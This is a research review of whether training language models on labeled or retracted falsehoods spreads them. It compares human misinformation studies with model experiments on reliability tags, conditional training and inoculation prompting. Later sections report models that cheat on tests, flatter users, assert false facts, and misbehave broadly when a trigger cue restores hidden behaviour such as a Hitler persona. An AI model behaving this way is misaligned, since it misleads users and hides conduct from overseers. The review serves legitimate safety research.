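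This reasoning belongs to the *model-updating* account, which holds that people build a mental picture of an event and base their answers on it. Continued influence occurs when they fail to revise that picture fully. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026), Hey, Schaper and Bayen looked for direct evidence of this. They gave 435 people a fictitious news report in which the sources of the original information and the retraction varied in credibility. They then assessed each reader's mental picture to see whether it explained how credibility changed continued influence. They conclude that the evidence supports the account.

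Other theories attribute continued belief in a corrected myth to how people retrieve memories. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024) summarizes two of them. In one, the false claim and its correction both remain in memory and compete, and a person who can't recollect the details believes the more familiar one. In the other, people remember what they read but not where it came from, so they confuse a rumor with a report.

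These theories can all be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If people fail to update their picture of an event, they need a new explanation to replace the false one, whereas if they fail to retrieve the correction, they need a correction that is easier to remember. The detailed corrections used by Swire and colleagues explained why a myth was wrong without offering another cause, yet their effects lasted longer than those of brief corrections, which suggests that retrieval plays at least some role.

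Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on continued influence by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), which found, from ten studies, that repeating the misconception in a correction made no significant difference to people's beliefs. That is less favorable to repetition than the results of Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky, but it doesn't support the old advice to leave the myth out.

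Continued influence does not always occur. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still damages people's impression of the accused. One found a small effect, two found none, and the combined results were inconclusive.

### Two effects with different baselines

People often confuse continued influence with backfire, because in both cases someone who has read a correction still believes the myth. The difference lies in the group that serves as the baseline. Suppose four groups of people later answer a question about a myth, with these invented results:

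| What the group read | Share who state the myth as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing about it | 10% |
| The myth | 50% |
| The myth, then a correction | 25% |
| Only a correction that repeats the myth | 10% |

The correction helps, lowering the share from 50% to 25%. But people who read both the myth and the correction are still 15 percentage points above those who never encountered the myth, a gap called continued influence. The correction would have backfired only if their share had been above 50%, or if the group that read only the correction had scored above 10%.

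In Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's second experiment, the four groups scored 5.01, 5.51, 4.98 and 4.99 after a week, in the same order as in the table. The correction therefore removed the claim's effect, leaving neither continued influence nor backfire. But this was an easier case than the warehouse fire, because participants first read each claim as an unverified post. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) defines continued influence as an effect of false information that people first receive as true.

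For language models, the exposure effect corresponds to the backfire comparison. If a model first encounters a claim, with its label, in fine-tuning, it is like the group that read only the correction, and its unexposed control is like the group that read nothing. If the model already learned the myth in pretraining, it is more like the group that read the myth and then a correction, and its control is like the group that read only the myth. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals instead tested continued influence, because the models learned the falsehoods as true and later trained on the right answers.

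### What carries over to models

The human evidence gives little support to the fear that repeating a myth to reject it will spread the myth. That doesn't show that labeled falsehoods are equally safe for models, because training is very different from reading. Training a model on a claim marked "FALSE" without masking gives it practice in producing the claim, which a person doesn't get from reading the same text. Training is closer to human reading when the false claim is in a masked user's turn.

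Psychologists propose that people can remember a claim separately from the occasion on which they read it, so they can forget the occasion and still remember the claim. This mechanism doesn't apply to language models either, because ordinary training gives a model no separate memory of the occasion. A label therefore affects the model only through what the model learns to predict from it or after it. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models could recognize a disclaimer and still pick up the plausible claim below it.

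A correction fades from a person's memory over a week, but a model's parameters don't change between the end of training and a user's question. The nearest equivalent to a delay is further training on other material. In the bushfire experiment, models lost the exact number but kept the story as training continued, which at least resembles human forgetting. Another possible equivalent is a question worded so differently from the training text that the model doesn't produce the correction. This failure could appear immediately, without any forgetting.

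The amount of exposure is also hard to compare. Participants usually read a claim one to three times, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, and even Tian and Rizoiu's small set contained 100 misleading passages. The human studies can't show what hundreds of labeled repetitions would do, and their results conflict even for a few repetitions. In the experiment by Skurnik and colleagues, the older adults did worse after three days with three warnings than with one, but Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick cite a 2011 experiment in which several retractions reduced continued influence more than one did.

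The advice to supply an alternative may also apply to language models, though for a different reason. Rejecting the claim that Lake Baikal is in Mongolia leaves a model with nothing in particular to write after "Lake Baikal is in", just as learning that the closet was empty leaves a reader with no cause for the fire. A correction that adds "Russia" trains the model on another answer. Neither Raza and colleagues nor Slocum and colleagues compared labels with and without the true answer on the same claims, so this benefit for models is still a prediction.

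The experimental methods transfer most directly to models. A test can use the same four groups, ask several questions about each claim, and collect free answers as well as ratings or choices between two options. It also needs to be large enough. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick found a statistically significant backfire in a comparison of 200 people in their first experiment, but it disappeared when they tried again. The bushfire experiment had three models in each group, and its result of three assertions against one is much weaker evidence.

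## Tags that mark a source as reliable or unreliable

Language models have learned how people use the word "FALSE", yet the models that Slocum and colleagues trained absorbed plausible claims printed below a warning. Perhaps a label changes what a model learns only after the model has seen evidence that the label predicts reliability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this idea with labels that initially had no meaning. Their model learned to rely less on text under a label that had previously marked unreliable statements, but the difference was small, and the model still absorbed some of the false statements.

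### Two random strings and a famous name

The labels, or *tags*, were random six-character strings, such as "qwerty". A tag introduced a definition, which linked a random alias to a famous person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training texts contained questions and answers about the alias. The answer "Queen" to the question "What did xyz do?" was evidence that the definition was true.

A second tag, such as "plmokn", always came with false definitions. The model might be trained on "plmokn abc Socrates", which falsely defines the alias abc as Socrates, and on another text indicating that abc was British. A definition and its questions never appeared in the same text, so the model could connect them only through the alias.

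| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | plmokn abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, separate question | What did xyz do? (Queen) | What was the nationality of abc? (United Kingdom) |
| Stage 2, definition only | qwerty bgn Darwin | plmokn qwe Curie |
| Test | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

Krasheninnikov's team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using data on 4,000 famous people. Six questions about each person covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. In the first stage, the team used each tag to introduce 1,000 people, trained the model on five questions about each person and tested it on the sixth. In the second stage, they used each tag to introduce 320 new people, trained the model without any questions about them and tested it on all six. They ran the experiment 20 times, each time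 with new random strings and a new division of the people.

In the second-stage test, an answer counted as correct if it fitted the definition, even if the definition had the unreliable tag. For example, the definition of qwe named Curie, so the correct answer was "scientist". A high score therefore means that the model used the definition. The second stage didn't reward the model for treating the tags differently, so any difference had to come from the first stage. The test questions didn't contain the tags, whereas some developers also put such markers into prompts when they use a model.

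### What got through

The model used the new definitions more when they carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They named the effect *implicit meta-learning* because the model had learned something about how to learn, although they used only ordinary next-token training. When they asked directly for a name ("What is the name of qwe?"), the model did worse overall, but the gap between the tags was wider.

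The first stage is more relevant to labeled falsehoods. It included 400 people whose aliases had questions but no definition, so they serve as a kind of control. Compared with this group, true definitions improved the model's answers and false ones made them slightly worse, even though the false definitions always carried the unreliable tag and five answers contradicted each one. The researchers suggest that the model associated the alias with the name simply because they appeared next to each other.

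This is a small harmful effect of exposure, but it is measured by lost accuracy, not by how often the model asserts the false claim. The tag also meant nothing to the model at first, so some of the loss may have occurred before the model learned to discount the tagged text.

Asked directly, the model never named the person whom the answers about abc really described. This isn't surprising, because the training text never linked the alias to that name, and many people share a century and a nationality. The text was like a disclaimer without a correction, since the only name it put beside "abc" was the wrong one.

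The second stage also included definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen, and on the direct question the model did better with these than with the definitions under the *reliable* tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this result, which reversed when they trained on both stages at once. The model may take any definition at face value by default, and the first stage may mostly have taught it to discount the unreliable tag, but then the reliable tag should at least have tied with the new one. Since the model didn't treat the unfamiliar tag as a warning, a developer who invents a new marker for false text shouldn't expect it to protect the model until training has taught the model what the marker means.

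### A tag's record

In the main experiment, the reliable tag always introduced true definitions and the unreliable tag always introduced false ones. The researchers also varied how often the tags were correct, keeping the rate the same for both. At 50%, when the tags carried no information, the model ignored them and made more use of definitions that fitted the answers. The more informative the tags were, the more the model differed in how it learned new definitions under each tag.

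At 95%, the tag's record outweighed the evidence about individual people. The model relied more on a false definition under the mostly reliable tag than on a true one under the mostly unreliable tag. A model that has learned to distrust the label "myth" may therefore discount a claim with that label even if the claim is true.

A different experiment found a much larger effect. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the model also saw a description without a source, which agreed with one of the two publications. The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20.

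| How often the unattributed descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model's answers agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The last row shows roughly how noisy the results are, since the model had no reason to favor either source there. GPT-3 is far larger than Pythia 2.8B, which may account for much of the contrast, but the tasks also differed. GPT-3 had two conflicting descriptions of each chatbot and could fall back on the trusted one. Pythia had only one definition for each alias, so if it ignored the definition it had nothing to put in its place. A label might therefore work better when the training text also supplies the true answer. However, the GPT-3 experiment only tested whether the model could recall the right description. When the researchers required it to behave as the trusted source described, the early results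 were inconclusive.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, also gave a model a choice between two claims. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, with two conflicting versions of each life. Some biographies began by naming an invented newspaper. For some of the people, extra biographies without a source supported one newspaper's version or the other's. The test on the remaining people measured which version the model preferred, not whether it would assert that version. When the support was evenly split, the model showed almost no preference between the newspapers. When one newspaper had more support, the model came to prefer its version. With support split nine to one, this preference took about ten passes through the data to develop fully.

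None of these experiments establishes how many examples a label needs. Pythia was trained on 1,000 people under each tag, and in a version of the experiment with images of handwritten digits, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect only with about 50 or more definitions. A recent result on a related skill suggests that more examples keep helping well beyond the first 100. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that models accepted about 16% of new facts from two public datasets without citing the prompt after training on 100 facts in the special block, and about 60% after training on 4,000. That training taught models to trust marked text, and teaching them to distrust text with a disclaimer may take more or fewer examples.

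### Label first, label last

Word order made a large difference. If the famous name came before the alias, the model did badly on the direct question, and the tags had no effect on how well it did. This fits an earlier finding, the *reversal curse*, that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

A tag at the end, as in "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", is the closest case to a correction. With the tag there, the model still made more use of the true definitions in the first stage. But when it learned new definitions in the second stage, the tag had no significant effect on its answers to the direct question and a weaker effect than usual on its answers to the ordinary questions. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model's internal representations, which separated the two groups of newspapers when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography but not when it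 came at the end.

Both results are consistent with left-to-right prediction, and they suggest that adding "That is false" after "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia" does not weaken what the model learns from the first sentence.

Larger models showed the effect more strongly. Among the Pythia models it became noticeable at one billion parameters, and it also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama-2-7B. Only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it when the questions were about films and books instead of people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count T5-3B, which has a different design, as another replication, but they are less confident in their appendix. T5's accuracy fell during training in one version, and there seemed to be no effect in another.

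### Does the model learn less or just use less?

If a label makes a model discount a claim, it could do so during training or when the model answers. In the first case, the model never properly learns to use the claim in its answers. In the second, the model has stored the claim in usable form but normally doesn't use it, and an unusual question might bring it out.

The *gradient alignment* hypothesis places the discount in training. A text's gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on that text fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. In plain gradient descent, a step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

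−η (g_d · g_q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, so learning the definition also makes the matching answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without changing its answer.

The researchers measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new aliases. The gradients for definitions and questions were already better aligned under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one. But the squared distance between the gradients was either no different between the tags or larger under the reliable tag, probably because the gradients under that tag were longer.

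Experiments on batch size, the number of texts used in each update, provide weaker support. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that training with small batches favors parameters for which the gradients of different texts align. In the experiments, the effect of the tags shrank as batches grew and nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything else, so the effect may have shrunk just because the model learned less well.

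Under the *selective retrieval* hypothesis, the model stores both kinds of definition but learns in the first stage that only those under the reliable tag help with questions, and it continues to use only those when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias. The classifier couldn't identify which tag had introduced the alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. It could do both when the alias came before the tag in training, so the method itself works. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, in a 2024 summary with the same title, calls the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". A weaker version remains possible, in which the model retrieves only from where it stores the reliable definitions.

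The evidence leans toward a change in learning, which is the more encouraging explanation for training on labeled falsehoods, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't repeat them. The training loss on definitions was practically the same under both tags, so the model became as good at reproducing the unreliable definitions as the reliable ones. A prompt that began with "plmokn qwe" would presumably still produce "Curie".

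Models may also retain more information about their training than the failed classifier suggests. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned in six stages, its internal activity showed how recently it had trained on a given name. So a model can keep some trace of when it learned something, which makes it less different from human readers, who sometimes remember where they read a claim.

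### Labels that already have a meaning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it helpful but incomplete to say that Pythia learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not", because nothing in the training rewarded the model for applying those meanings to new aliases. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related reading, in which a model works out from its training data which source is reliable.

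In a short experiment, they also skipped the first stage and used the real words "is" and "is not" as the tags, so that the model trained on statements like "qwe is not Curie". The model made more use of the "is" statements than of the "is not" statements when asked for the name, but not when asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. They give no scores, and the model may have made little use of either kind of statement on the attribute questions. Still, a developer who asked only for the name would have concluded that the negation worked.

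Models already tend to treat some kinds of text as more reliable than others before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that when the fine-tuning data gave no evidence about which style was reliable, Llama-2-7B preferred the newspaper-style version of a biography to the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, and the well-spelled version to the misspelled one in 59.5%. These preferences are easy to change. The preference for newspapers disappeared when support was evenly split between the two styles, and it reversed when support favored the novels nine to one. Li and colleagues propose that models favor the features of texts that agree with one another. That might be why apparent credibility made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' study, where all the documents agreed.

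Experiments on newer models have mostly put the label in the prompt, where the model only has to read it. Even then, a warning often has little effect. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes giving Gemma and Qwen models a hint on four-option exam questions, along with the accuracy of the hint's source. Both moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when told that the source was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing, or never right. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that untrustworthy sources influenced every tested model's summaries, despite instructions to ignore them.

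Models seem to learn which sources to trust better from training examples than from being told. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li and Chu (2026) found that most of 27 models couldn't tell helpful outside information from harmful, but improved after fine-tuning on varied examples of both. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that networks trained on tasks with partly unreliable descriptions learned to rely on descriptions as much as their training justified.

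A developer could give a disclaimer the same kind of record. For some myths, the training data would include the labeled falsehood and, in separate texts, ordinary questions with the true answers. For the rest, it would include only the labeled falsehood. If the model learns to discount the label, it should assert the remaining myths less often than a model trained on the same labeled texts without the questions. Comparing it with a model that never saw those myths would show whether exposure to them still has an effect. The disclaimer should come before the claim, and the tests should include questions that require using the claim as well as ones that ask for it directly.

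## Training with markers for good and bad text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used their tags only in training. A developer can also put a marker in the prompt when people use the model, or have software check the output for one. Several methods for handling bad training text differ mainly in whether and how they use markers after training. Researchers built most of these methods to control behavior or style, and only some of the experiments involve false claims.

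### A marker before every sentence

*Conditional training* means training a model on good and bad text with a marker before each, then using the good marker at test time. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied it to models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. They trained each model from scratch in four steps:

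1. Split each document into sentences, and have an automatic classifier score every sentence, for example for how likely it is to be toxic.
2. Put a good marker before each sentence that passes a threshold and a bad marker before each one that fails.
3. Train on all of it, markers included, with the ordinary next-word objective.
4. At test time, start the output with the good marker and set the probability of the bad marker to zero.

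Training still teaches the model to write toxic sentences, but only after a marker that never appears when the model is used. Training with markers is similar to putting a disclaimer before a false claim, except that it also marks acceptable text.

The average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training also helped models avoid personal information, such as email addresses, and follow a style guide for Python code.

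They also tested filtering, which drops the worst documents and repeats the rest until the model has processed the same amount of text. The filtered model is the closest thing in the study to a control that saw no bad text. Conditional training did better than filtering on toxicity and personal information but worse on code style. So on two of the three tasks, including the worst documents with a marker led to no more bad output than leaving them out.

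This comparison is rough. Filtering used each document's average score, so rude sentences on mostly polite pages stayed in the training data without a marker. The same classifier assigned the markers and graded the output, so any kind of toxic text it failed to recognize got the good marker in training and passed the test.

Another method was unlikelihood training, which applies the kind of direct penalty that Raza and colleagues' vaccine lacks. When another model wrote prompts designed to draw out bad text, the penalized model held up best on toxicity but worst on personal information. The conditionally trained models did much better than standard ones under the same attack. The good marker made bad text rarer, but the prompts could still draw it out. Over ten rounds, as the attacking model built on its most successful prompts, every model's output got worse, with no sign of leveling off.

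The markers also worked better when training included them from the start. On personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers added halfway through. New markers made the models worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, which is far more text than the 32,220 examples in the vaccine experiment. Ordinary words like "false" may avoid this problem, since a model has already learned how people use them.

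Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods among the undesirable content that models copy from the web, but none of their three tasks involves falsehoods. This omission matters because toxicity is visible in the sentence itself, so a model can learn that insults follow the bad marker and apply this to insults it has never seen. But "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia" looks just like a true sentence about geography, so the model may have to learn claim by claim which marker applies.

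### A tag for the software to avoid

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a single warning tag. They scored web text for harmfulness and added the tag only to harmful passages, with copies at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

At test time, the software leaves this tag out of the prompt and drafts several continuations at once. After each word, it checks how likely the model is to write the tag next and discards the half of the drafts where the tag is most likely. This uses the model to detect its own bad output. Slocum and colleagues' models could recognize labeled documents as false, and a search like this would use that ability while the model writes. If the software drafted "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia" and the model gave the tag a high probability, the software would discard that draft.

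Maini and colleagues instead measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The table gives their success rate after safety training and then further training on harmless math problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
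| The same plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus the warning tag and the search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made things worse here. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never encountered harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. This argument for exposure applies only partly to false claims. A model may need to have seen a myth to reject it when a user brings it up, but not to avoid bringing it up itself.

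Maini and colleagues' approach to rewriting text is also worth copying. They instructed a language model to put harmful material in context so that each sentence would be safe even when read alone. Many labeled falsehoods would not meet this standard. In "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia. That is false", the first sentence is wrong when read alone. "Some people wrongly place Lake Baikal in Mongolia" does meet the standard, and it trains the model to write "Mongolia" only after words that signal a mistake.

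As in the earlier study, the results depended on when the tag was introduced. About 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the tag was used in pretraining, compared with about 30% when it appeared only in fine-tuning.

### An instruction that appears only in training

In *inoculation prompting*, the marker is an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. The developer adds it to the training prompts, fine-tunes the model, and then uses the model without it. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko's proposal for health misinformation has this form.

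Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish at test time but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

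They think the instruction works by making the unwanted part of the answer less surprising. The loss formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability p of 0.001 after an English question. The word adds 6.9 to the loss, and training pushes the word's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.999. If the instruction raises p to 0.9, the word adds only 0.1 to the loss, and 1 − p falls to 0.1. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change how it answers in general.

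One of their experiments tests this idea quite directly. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, for unclear reasons.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found further support using four kinds of flawed training data, including programs that cheat on their tests and replies that always agree with the user. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally gave better protection when used in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction drew out the behavior. Unrelated instructions worked poorly, so a difference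 between the training and test prompts doesn't explain the effect on its own.

The effect was sensitive to wording. In the experiment on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

The surprise account suggests that ordinary disclaimers are weak because they don't specify which falsehood will follow. "The next sentence is false" does little to help a model predict "Mongolia", whereas an instruction to place Lake Baikal in Mongolia lets it predict the word almost perfectly. This may be part of why Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend worked in chats where warnings failed.

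Nearly all the inoculation results concern habits, such as using a language, cheating or flattering, and none of these experiments tests whether a model learns a particular false fact. Tan and colleagues also warn that inoculated behavior can still appear. Their models misbehaved very occasionally with no instruction, and certain system prompts brought the misbehavior back fairly easily.

### Cues that bring the behavior back

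*Conditional misalignment* examines this last problem. It builds on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves broadly, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous advice. Three common remedies hid this misbehavior without removing it.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. When the researchers set the questions at sea, some answers were harmful, including 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. In a similar experiment, where 20% of the training data was insecure code, asking for answers as a Python string raised the rate of bad answers to 22.3%.

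Training on helpful conversations afterwards helped more. After 10,000 examples, a model previously trained on insecure code gave bad answers to only 0.41% of questions in the Python format, though this was still about ten times the rate without the format.

To test inoculation prompting, the remaining remedy, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked for the model's name in a special answer format from the training data. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers restored the training instruction. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the behavior in some of them.

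A marker in the training data can make bad behavior depend on context, and anything that resembles the marker may then trigger that behavior, even if it means the opposite. In the earlier formula, similar wording raises P(F). If false claims work the same way, the request "Don't tell me anything false about Lake Baikal" could lead a model trained on disclaimers to repeat them. How close the resemblance must be varies a lot. With a different inoculation instruction, only near-copies of it brought back the Hitler persona.

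In another experiment, the researchers told models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and be truthful otherwise, then fine-tuned them on about 6,000 such wrong answers with the instruction included. After training on its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1 misbehaved in 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions when the instruction was present at test time. Similar or opposite instructions did not cause misbehavior. After training on another model's wrong answers, it misbehaved in 21.6% of its answers with the original instruction, and those other instructions also caused misbehavior.

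The surprise account fits this result, because a model predicts its own lies best. In further tests, two other models misbehaved more in the presence of such cues when the loss on the training answers was higher. These tests show a possible side effect of training on labeled falsehoods, but they measured broad misbehavior rather than how often a model repeated its false trivia answers.

### Facts that hold only inside a tag

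*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* deals with facts, but with the opposite goal. It trains a model on tagged false documents so that the model will accept any new claim placed in the tag.

For the training to succeed, the model must believe a claim when it is tagged and not believe it when the tag is absent. The main model, Qwen3-8B, learned the first part well. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, it accepted the tagged claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts. When a user twice told it that the claim was wrong, a version trained on about 1,000 facts still maintained the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

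Three learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the parameters) worked equally well when the claim was in the tag. Without the tag, only the lowest rate left the model as skeptical as before. At the two higher rates, it accepted false facts outside the tag. Testing only tagged prompts would not have revealed this difference.

When the researchers trained the model only on tagged documents, it accepted false facts even when the tag was absent, 56% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 77% at the highest. They fixed this by adding ordinary chats, answered by the original model, in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question. These chats made up only 5.6% of the final training set.

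This suggests adding chats answered by the original model to the labeled falsehoods, which would take little effort. Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into their training data, but web pages, unlike these chats, don't show a model how to answer a user when no disclaimer is present. None of these studies tried combining such chats with a disclaimer, which has to make the model reject the claim and not merely confine it to labeled text.

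Even with the tag, training on false documents made the model more likely to treat invented things as real when none of the documents mentioned them. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, and the tag-trained model 11.6%. Models trained in the usual way on documents about one false fact averaged 34.3%, so the effect was smaller with the tag than without it.

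The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" in the translations. The original model's translations contained many such words when it read false statements in a system prompt. The trained models' translations contained almost none when the statements were inside the tag, and about a fifth as many as the original's when the statements were outside it. A developer training on labeled falsehoods wants the model to get better at flagging false statements everywhere instead.

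### The same kind of lies with the instruction removed

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer questions wrongly, kept its confident wrong answers, and deleted the instruction before fine-tuning on those answers, so the training data had no marker. This reverses inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to data that lacks one. Some of the trivia questions came from *Conditional misalignment*.

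The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B and questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, with wrong answers sorted into five levels of severity. For example, a trivia answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst.

After training, the model gave similarly wrong answers to new questions in the same subject. But when it had to choose among six written answers, it still gave the true one the highest probability. A multiple-choice exam would therefore not have detected the wrong answers that users were getting.

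Many models also became broadly misaligned. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, models became more misaligned the more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is the conflict between a model's output and what it represents as true. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to imitate a troll, because absurd answers look like trolling.

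Their second experiment helps to separate these explanations because it avoids absurd answers. They trained models on one false fact at a time, for 12 false facts, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. The training data contained answers to questions that didn't assume either the true or the false version. They produced each false dataset twice, using different instructions. One instruction told the model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. The other described a world in which the false fact held, such as one where Britain had stayed, and told the model that this was true. They deleted both instructions before training.

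All the models then asserted their false fact, but those trained on the answers from the coherent world were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. These models had also mostly come to represent the false fact as true, according to a classifier applied to their internal activity. Across the facts, the models that kept more of their original belief misbehaved more.

This supports the conflict explanation but doesn't prove it. The two sets of answers also differed in wording. A simple word-counting program could tell them apart 89% of the time when it had seen examples about the same facts, but it did little better than chance on a new fact. Two safety filters found almost nothing harmful in either set, though subtler differences in tone could still have affected the result.

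The results leave a developer with an awkward choice if a false claim gets into training without its label. The model may still know the truth but become less trustworthy in general, or it may behave better because it believes the false claim.

### Where the marker appears

The experiments fit together better if we ask of each one where the model encounters the marker.

| Marker in training | Marker at test time | Example | Subject | Result |
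|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the good one | Conditional training | Style and personal information | Much less bad text |
| Yes | No, but the software avoids it | Warning tag | Harmful requests | Fewer requests succeed |
| Yes | No | Inoculation prompting | Mostly habits | Bad behavior mostly disappears |
| Yes | Yes, or something similar | Inoculation prompting with a cue | Behavior | Bad behavior often returns |
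| Yes | Yes | Facts in a tag | Facts | The model usually accepts the claim |
| No | Yes | Facts in a tag, untrained model | Facts | The model rarely accepts the claim as its own knowledge |
| No | No | Lies without the instruction | Facts and behavior | The model asserts falsehoods and may misbehave broadly |

Training on labeled falsehoods is normally similar to inoculation prompting, because the disclaimer appears in training but not in the user's question. But using a marker only in training doesn't guarantee a good result. Slocum and colleagues tested both warnings and an instruction to pretend this way, and only the instruction, when used in chats, kept models from learning plausible claims.

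Conditional training suggests giving true text its own marker and starting every answer with it. The model would then answer under a marker it had seen only with true claims, instead of under no marker. Korbak and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but they come from small models trained from scratch to avoid rude or private text, so whether it would make models more accurate about facts is a guess.

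Users can also supply a marker by accident. A teacher might ask a chatbot for ten false statements about lakes for a quiz, and "Lake Baikal is in Mongolia" would be a good answer. If the teacher then asks where Lake Baikal is, the model has to give a true answer in a conversation that now resembles the labeled falsehoods in its training data.

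## Mathematical mistakes followed by their corrections

Training on mistakes can make a model more accurate, even when the training rewards it for writing them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. In some versions, half of the attempted steps were mistakes followed immediately by a retraction. Models trained on these versions solved more problems than models trained on flawless solutions. This is the best evidence against the idea that a language model copies every error in its training data, but there are good reasons to doubt that the result extends to myths.

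### A solution with a retracted step

A computer program generated the problems and could check every step of a solution. In one problem about bags in school studios, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12, so 17 + 13 is 7 and Central High has 7 film studios. Each film studio also has school daypacks, 12 more than the total of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios.

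Shortened and in plainer words, the solution in the training data looks like this:

> School daypacks in each dance studio: 17.
> School daypacks in each film studio: *go back*.
> Messenger backpacks in each film studio: 13.
> Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7.
> School daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

The mistake is in the second line, which starts calculating the film studios' daypacks before the solution has the two numbers needed. "Go back" stands for a special token that retracts the step, and the last line calculates the same quantity correctly. Skipping ahead like this is the most common reasoning mistake models make on these problems.

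Each inserted mistake is a wrong choice about what to calculate next. The text stops after naming the quantity, so it never gives a wrong number. A labeled falsehood, by contrast, is a complete false statement.

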